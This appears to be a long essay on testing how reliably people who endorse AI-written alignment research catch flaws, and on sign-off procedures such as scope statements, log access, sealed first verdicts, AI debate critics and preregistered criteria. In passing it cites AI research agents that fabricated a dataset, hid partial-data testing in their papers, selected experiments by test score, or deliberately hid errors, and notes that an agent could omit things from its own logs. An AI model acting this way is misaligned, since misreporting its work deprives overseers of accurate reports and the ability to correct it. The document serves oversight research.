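Endorsers may be more careful with conclusions they dislike. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a report on the same medical trial. Those whose version reported no difference between treatments found more errors than those whose version reported a positive result. An alignment researcher might similarly check an alarming result more thoroughly than a reassuring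 one, or the reverse. Testers could find out by planting the same flaw in two papers with opposite conclusions.

### Research that has already been finished

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents, and people working with them, on research problems solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the testers know outcomes the agents do not. With a small change, the same method could test endorsers.

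Suppose a team has discovered that a training method stops small models from flattering users but fails on large ones. The team keeps this secret, gives an AI agent access only to small models, and asks it to investigate whether the method will work on large ones. If the agent writes a paper concluding that it will, and an endorser approves the paper, the team records a false endorsement. This tests whether the endorser can catch a bad inference that the agent made itself, rather than one that a tester invented.

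The closest study to this so far is by Kirgis and colleagues, who assessed AI-written papers using a method they call shadow evaluation. They tested the agents, not endorsers, but other reviewers who had never seen the original research could now read the same AI-written papers, and testers could compare their verdicts with those of the original authors. However, two papers are far too few to estimate anyone's error rate, and both were bad, so they can't be used to test whether a reviewer recognises good work. Adding more would take a lot of expert time, because each one takes days to grade.

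Unpublished research on alignment is also scarce. Bowkis and colleagues note that weaker models have earlier training cut-offs, so there is more finished research they haven't seen. Using weaker models helps when testing agents, but it helps less when testing human endorsers, who may have read the research when it came out and may find a weaker model's mistakes easier to catch. The original team can also be wrong, so this method works best for questions with a fairly definite answer, such as whether a fix still worked on a larger model.

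### Tasks that only specialists can grade

Bowkis and colleagues also propose using tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge and hard for everyone else. Testers treat the specialist's verdict as the right answer and measure how often non-specialists reach it, with or without help. For example, statisticians could grade an agent's analyses, and alignment researchers with little training in statistics could decide which ones to endorse. The researchers would be judging work they cannot fully check, much as they may one day have to do with all of an advanced AI's work.

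The proposal includes no results, but older experiments have a similar structure, including the one in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge answers about long passages. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed AI-written code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but some did not know the software libraries it used. An AI critic found substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors who used the critic wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. This suggests that testers should give endorsers the same tools they will use in practice.

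It is unclear how far such results apply to research that no specialist can judge. A non-specialist who fails a statistics test lacks knowledge that somebody else has, but on a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, the specialists may all have the same blind spot. A test that used their verdict as the right answer would then reward endorsers for sharing that blind spot.

### Forecasts that someone scores later

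An endorser can also put a probability on something that will become known, such as whether another team will get the same result. Researchers have tested this kind of forecast with prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates. A contract's price is roughly the group's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on psychology studies that other teams were repeating. The markets were right about 71% of 41 replications, which was better than a survey of the same participants. But only 16 of the studies replicated, so anyone who always predicted failure would have been right 61% of the time. The markets did better in a project by Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018), who repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and the markets were right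 about 18, compared with 13 for someone who always predicted success. Researchers as a group can evidently tell to some extent which published findings will hold up, but an individual endorser could be much better or worse.

The Brier score is a common way to grade an individual's forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Testers average the scores over many forecasts, and a lower average is better. An endorser who gives a result a 90% chance of replicating scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

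This rule rewards honesty. Suppose an endorser believes a result has a 70% chance of replicating. Their expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they exaggerate and say 100%. A simpler rule that used the distance between p and o without squaring it would encourage exaggeration, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

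Forecasts can be well calibrated and still be useless for telling good results from bad. Suppose six of ten results replicate. One endorser gives every result a 60% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. This endorser is perfectly calibrated but, in Goldman's terms, a non-discriminating reflector. Another gives 90% to six results, five of which replicate, and 20% to the other four, one of which replicates, and scores 0.16. Testers should therefore compare an endorser's score with the score from always forecasting the average replication rate.

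What the endorser forecasts also matters. Rerunning the invented deception test would only repeat its fault, so it would be better to ask whether a new test, built by people who had not seen the first, would also find that the model lies in less than 5% of cases. If building a new test for every result is too expensive, testers could collect forecasts on all the results and retest a random few, as long as the endorsers don't know in advance which ones.

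### Do planted flaws resemble an AI system's mistakes?

An endorser who is good at finding planted flaws may be worse at finding the flaws in AI-generated research. People plant flaws they can think of, which reviewers can probably think of too, but an AI system can make stranger ones. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports that an AI research system, asked to choose from a list of 20 datasets, picked from the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. Few testers would think of planting that mistake. Training AI systems on human approval could make their flaws even harder to find, since it favours errors that reviewers overlook.

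Suppose a hypothetical endorser finds 60% of planted flaws. Half of an agent's real flaws are similar to the planted ones, and the endorser finds 60% of those but only 10% of the rest. The true detection rate is then 35%, and the false-endorsement rate is 65% rather than the 40% estimated from planted flaws. If the endorser approves 90% of sound results, an approval raises the probability that a result is sound from 50% to 58%, rather than to the 69% implied by the planted-flaw estimate.

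The evidence that planted flaws are easier to find is mixed. McAleese and colleagues report that people found inserted bugs in code harder to spot than the AI's natural ones. But a person had already caught every natural bug in their collection, so it lacked the hardest ones. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) found that AI-made bugs generally differ from human ones, but programmers described most of them as easy to diagnose. Some mistakes in AI-written research are also fairly plain. According to Liu and colleagues, one study found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven AI-written manuscripts. Tests with planted flaws may therefore measure an endorser's reliability fairly for many of today's errors but overstate it for the errors that get through review.

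Testers could reduce the gap by using real mistakes from AI-generated research as the seeded flaws. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* gives some examples. In one run, an AI system tested its method on only part of the data, and in another it made up a dataset to save time. It disclosed neither in the paper. These are omissions, like the errors that every system in Litvak's test missed. An endorser might find them only by reading the code.

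A collection like this can contain only mistakes that somebody has found. Litvak suggests that if reviewers catch only 10% of a certain type of error, testers can correct for this by assuming there are ten times as many as reviewers have found. This fails for any type of error that nobody catches, because the count to be multiplied is zero.

Testers can also look for flaws in work that the endorser has already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran their AI critic on ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, and it found hundreds of errors. Suppose testers pick 30 of an endorser's approved papers at random, spend several weeks on each, and find serious flaws in 12. Then about 40% of the papers this person approves are seriously flawed, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%, and the true figure may be higher because testers can miss flaws too. This method uses real flaws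 and directly estimates what a reader of an endorsement wants to know, but the estimate would no longer apply if the AI agent's work got better or worse.

An AI can plant the flaws instead of a person. For *FLAWS* (2025), two AI models inserted errors that undermined the main claims of several hundred papers. Errors that an AI makes on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident, but testers can use deliberate errors to make the test harder. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them. Liu and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under some conditions, though it did not test people. An endorser's results on hidden errors would probably understate how well they catch the errors of an agent that is not trying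 to deceive anyone. Testers could report these results alongside those on ordinary planted flaws, so that readers see a range instead of a single figure that overstates reliability.

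## How should a sign-off be organised so that it informs others?

A precise estimate of one endorser's error rate could take 100 working days, so most teams won't have one soon. They can still change how people sign off on research so that readers learn more from each approval. Medicine, psychology and academic publishing have procedures that a team could borrow.

### Saying what was checked

In the invented endorsement chain, the researcher checked some statistics and 20 transcripts, and the board learned only that the paper was "internally reviewed". A scope statement, written by the endorser, would have preserved the details by recording what they checked, how they checked it, and what they took on trust.

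Endorsers should state separately whether they reran the code, re-derived the result, read the paper or relied on a colleague, whom they should name. A signature alone does not show which of these they did.

Suppose the researcher in the chain had two days for the paper instead of an afternoon. Their scope statement might look like this (the details are invented):

| Claim in the paper | What the endorser did | What the endorser found |
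| --- | --- | --- |
| The new model lied in 2% of 400 situations | Reran the code | The same figure, 8 lies |
| The agent scored the replies correctly | Re-derived the scores of 60 replies without seeing the agent's | Agreed on all 8 lies, but found one more among 52 replies that the agent had scored as honest |
| The older model lied in 11% of situations | Relied on a colleague, who reran that test in March | Has not seen the colleague's notes |
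| The situations resemble real use | Read 40 of the 400 | They seemed varied; did not open the files that the model saw |
| A low score predicts honesty after release | Nothing | No opinion |

The endorser would add how long the review took, which AI tools they used, whether they own shares in the company, and which decisions the paper is good enough for. Here, they might accept it for comparing the two models on this test but not for deciding on a release.

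Rescoring 52 replies turned up one extra lie. If the agent missed lies at the same rate in the replies that nobody rescored, the model lied in about 4% of situations rather than 2%. The board would also learn that nobody had opened the files, which contained the telltale file name.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes that authors prepare a related document, a "blueprint" that lists a paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and records how they support or contradict one another. Reviewers could then check one link at a time instead of working out the argument's structure from the prose, and the author would do the extra work only once. An endorser could attach a scope statement to each link. So far, the blueprint is a proposal with a proof-of-concept prototype.

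An endorser who keeps notes could probably write a scope statement in half an hour. The statement doesn't improve the checking, though, and a long list of checks could reassure readers too much. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The statement should therefore record what each check found, not just that it took place.

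### Access to logs and code

An endorser who has only the finished paper can't see what the agent left out. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* measured how much it helps to have the logs and code too. The researchers chose four faults, such as letting test data leak into training or reporting only the best of many runs, and assembled 200 cases for each, half of which had the fault. An AI model looked for the fault using the paper alone, and then using the logs and code as well.

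The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for leaked test data, from 46% to 80%, which makes sense because a leak is visible in the code but may leave no trace in the paper.

We can treat a pass from the model as an endorsement. From the paper alone, the model passed 56% of the sound cases and 53% of the flawed ones, so a pass raised the probability that a case was sound from 50% to only 51%. With the records, it passed 70% of the sound cases and 22% of the flawed ones, so a pass raised the probability to 76%.

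People might do better or worse than the model. The model's instructions described the fault it should look for, which a real endorser wouldn't know, and the researchers had planted some of the faults by hand. The audit that Liu and colleagues cite found a similar improvement, but it may be another version of the same study, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

The records are easy to store but slow to read. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment worked for about 800 hours, and nobody could read a full record of that. An endorser can instead look up particular decisions, such as which runs the agent dropped and which files the tested model could see. The record should come from a system the agent cannot edit, since an agent that writes its own log could leave the same things out of the log and the paper. A company that won't publish its logs can still show them to the endorser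 in confidence, and the endorser can say so in the scope statement.

### A sealed first verdict

A team can first give an endorser only the question, the method and the data, so that the AI's explanation and colleagues' opinions don't influence the endorser too early. The endorser writes down how likely the result is to be sound, and why, and a coordinator keeps the note. The endorser then reads the explanation and the opinions and gives a final verdict. The team publishes both verdicts.

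Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for a step that interrupts quick judgement and makes people think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), it began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists, pauses and rules like naming an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them.

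| Condition | Right answers when the AI was wrong | Right answers overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI did far better on the same questions. Across all questions, forcing made no real difference. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than just waiting.

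Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would be violent. *Who Does What?* notes that forcing has made automation bias worse in some studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave their own first estimates slightly more weight than the AI's, but still moved towards the AI's whether or not this improved their answer, especially under time pressure.

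*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared answering before and after seeing an AI's opinion, using 70 clinicians. Those who answered first scored 82% in the end, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 percentage points better. The AI was very accurate on these cases, so following it usually helped. An endorser can't assume that an agent's alignment research is as accurate.

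A first verdict may therefore do little for the endorser's accuracy. It mainly benefits readers, who can see what the endorser thought before reading the AI's explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an endorser sees 100 sound and 100 flawed results, and at first approves 80 of the sound ones and 30 of the flawed ones. After reading the explanations, they approve another 15 sound results and 30 flawed ones.

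| Verdicts | Sound | Flawed | Chance that the result is sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved from the start | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Approved only after the explanation | 15 | 30 | 33% |
| All final approvals | 95 | 60 | 61% |

Readers who see both verdicts, rather than only the final one, can trust the early approvals more and be suspicious of the late ones, instead of treating every approval as 61% likely to be right. In practice, some changes of mind are for the better. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who had diagnosed first corrected 35% to 47% of their mistakes after seeing the AI's suggestions, though they sometimes gave up correct diagnoses too. With enough paired verdicts, a team could find out which kind of change is more common among its own endorsers.

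Recording the endorser's confidence also helps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people. When participants disagreed with an AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had been least sure of their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most sure.

The AI shouldn't see the first verdict either. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's answers, but found signs that the answers had influenced it anyway. If an endorser includes their verdict when asking a chatbot for a second opinion, its answer may be biased towards that verdict.

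Answering first added about a minute per case in that trial, though the difference could be due to chance. For a research paper, it might add a day, because the endorser has to work out from the data what the agent has already explained.

### A reviewer who argues the other side

The endorser of an AI-written paper usually hears from only one advocate. Researchers who study the oversight of advanced AI call a similar arrangement "consultancy". A single AI argues for an answer, which may be wrong, and a judge decides whether to believe it. In a debate, a second AI argues for the opposite answer. A team could imitate debate by asking a reviewer, human or AI, to write the strongest case that a result is flawed, whatever the reviewer thinks of it.

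Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong AI models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. When a single AI consultant advised the judges instead, they agreed with it more often as it became stronger, and their accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI models as judges and found that without such a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

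More recent experiments with people are moderately encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but stayed about the same with a single advocate (51% before, 49% after). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single advocate reduced it by 1.3%.

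An accuracy of 58% is still not much better than chance, and these judges were laypeople. But an endorser who has only the agent's paper is in much the same position as a judge who hears one side, and hearing one side did not help the judges in either experiment.

Debate doesn't always help. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and an invented language, along with an AI they could question. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. The AI alone was right 75% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong. An endorser most needs help in those cases, so the result is worth testing in a repeat experiment.

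AI judges seem to benefit from debate less reliably than people do. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered a small open model's from 72% to 48%. A team that lets an AI decide whether the critic has won should therefore test that AI first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the most successful of several ways to oversee a stronger AI, but became less successful as the gap in ability widened.

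Carro and colleagues also found that discussion added nothing once people had read a debate. Combining readers' separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65%. A team with several endorsers could show them both sides and collect their verdicts before they talk to each other.

This is probably the most expensive procedure because it needs a second expert who understands the work. An AI critic is cheaper, but if it is a copy of the model that wrote the paper, it may miss the same flaws. A good critic can also make a sound result look doubtful, so the team should publish the critic's case with the endorser's reply.

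### Criteria fixed in advance

People who have already seen a result can easily find reasons why it was a fair test. Some journals avoid this with registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and the method before there are any results, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the researchers find.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists are surely not right 96% of the time, so many failed hypotheses must be missing from ordinary papers. Part of the gap may have other causes, because many registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt.

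AI agents can be selective too. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* had two AI research systems choose which of five experiments to take forward. One system normally never chose the experiment with the worst training results, but it did so 49% of the time when the researchers swapped the test scores to give that experiment the best one. For the other system, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Once an agent has used a test score to choose an experiment, that score is no longer a fair test of the experiment.

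Before the experiment for an AI-written alignment paper begins, the endorser could write down which measure matters, how many runs the agent may make, and what would lead them to refuse to sign off. For the deception test, they might refuse if the model could tell the test situations from ordinary use. Somebody would then have had to check whether it could, and might have noticed the file name.

An agent that can finish an experiment in half an hour could run it before registering the plan. Human researchers mostly don't create this problem, but with agents the team needs logs that show which came first. Fixed criteria also don't suit exploratory research, where nobody yet knows what to measure, and choosing a benchmark early doesn't improve it if it measures the wrong thing.

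### Refusals and a name

Three approvals may badly mislead readers if two other experts refused and nobody said so. To prevent this, a team can log every request for an endorsement before the expert opens the paper, then record whether the expert approved, refused, could not tell, or declined without reading. Publishing the totals and reasons would give readers most of what they need, and experts who fear upsetting a company could stay anonymous.

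A sign-off form needs a separate box for "could not tell", and experts may need encouragement to use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. Offering them money for accuracy made them somewhat more willing, but still less willing than people without advice. This is another reason to ask experts for a first verdict before they read the AI's explanation.

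Keeping a log of requests takes reviewers almost no time, but a company could get around it by asking experts informally first and sending official requests only to those who seemed likely to approve. Experts who agree to endorse results could insist that informal requests be logged too.

Each sign-off should also name a person answerable for it. When a safety report names nobody, an outsider doesn't know whom to ask. The named person should answer questions, correct the endorsement if someone finds a flaw, and keep a dated list of changes. Readers of the August version of the study on ten alignment failures would have learned from such a list that the word "reliably" was later removed from its title.

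Nobody can personally check everything in a large safety assessment. The person who signs it could instead answer for how the team organised the checking, while each person who wrote a scope statement answers for their own part. The signatory also needs the power to refuse to sign, because otherwise the role would only give the company someone to blame.

It is uncertain how much more carefully people check when they have something at stake. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies, and this had no significant effect on accuracy. But a £6 bonus is not comparable to having a career at stake. Naming the person who signs off is also useful even if it doesn't make them more careful, because readers then know whose record to look up.

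### Where to start with little reviewer time

Suppose a team has 20 reviewer-days a month and its agents write 40 papers a month (the numbers are invented). Scope statements take half an hour each, so writing them for every paper would take 2.5 days. A sealed verdict adds a day per paper and a critic adds three, so using both on every paper would take 160 days. The team has time for scope statements on every paper, but for sealed verdicts and critics on very few.

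An organisation should begin by saving logs and code, because it may not be able to recover them later and saving them takes no reviewer time. In the same week, it can start writing scope statements, naming a signatory and logging requests. It should then set criteria for experiments that have not begun, which might take an hour or two per experiment.

The team could then use sealed verdicts and critics for the two papers that matter most to the next release and a third chosen at random. That would take 12 days and leave 5.5 days for reviewing the other 37 papers. If this is still too much, the team should drop the critics first, since they take the most time and the evidence for them is mixed.

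No published study seems to have tested any of these procedures on people who endorse alignment research. The audit of logs and code comes closest because it used AI-written machine-learning papers, but its reviewer was an AI. The experiments on first verdicts and debate used tasks involving meals, medical cases and general knowledge, and the comparison of registered reports comes from psychology. The case for scope statements and published refusals rests mainly on argument.

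A team could begin to fill this gap while using the procedures. It could mix papers with deliberately planted flaws into its endorsers' ordinary work and choose at random which papers get a sealed verdict or a critic. It could then measure how many more flaws the endorsers catch for each extra day of work.
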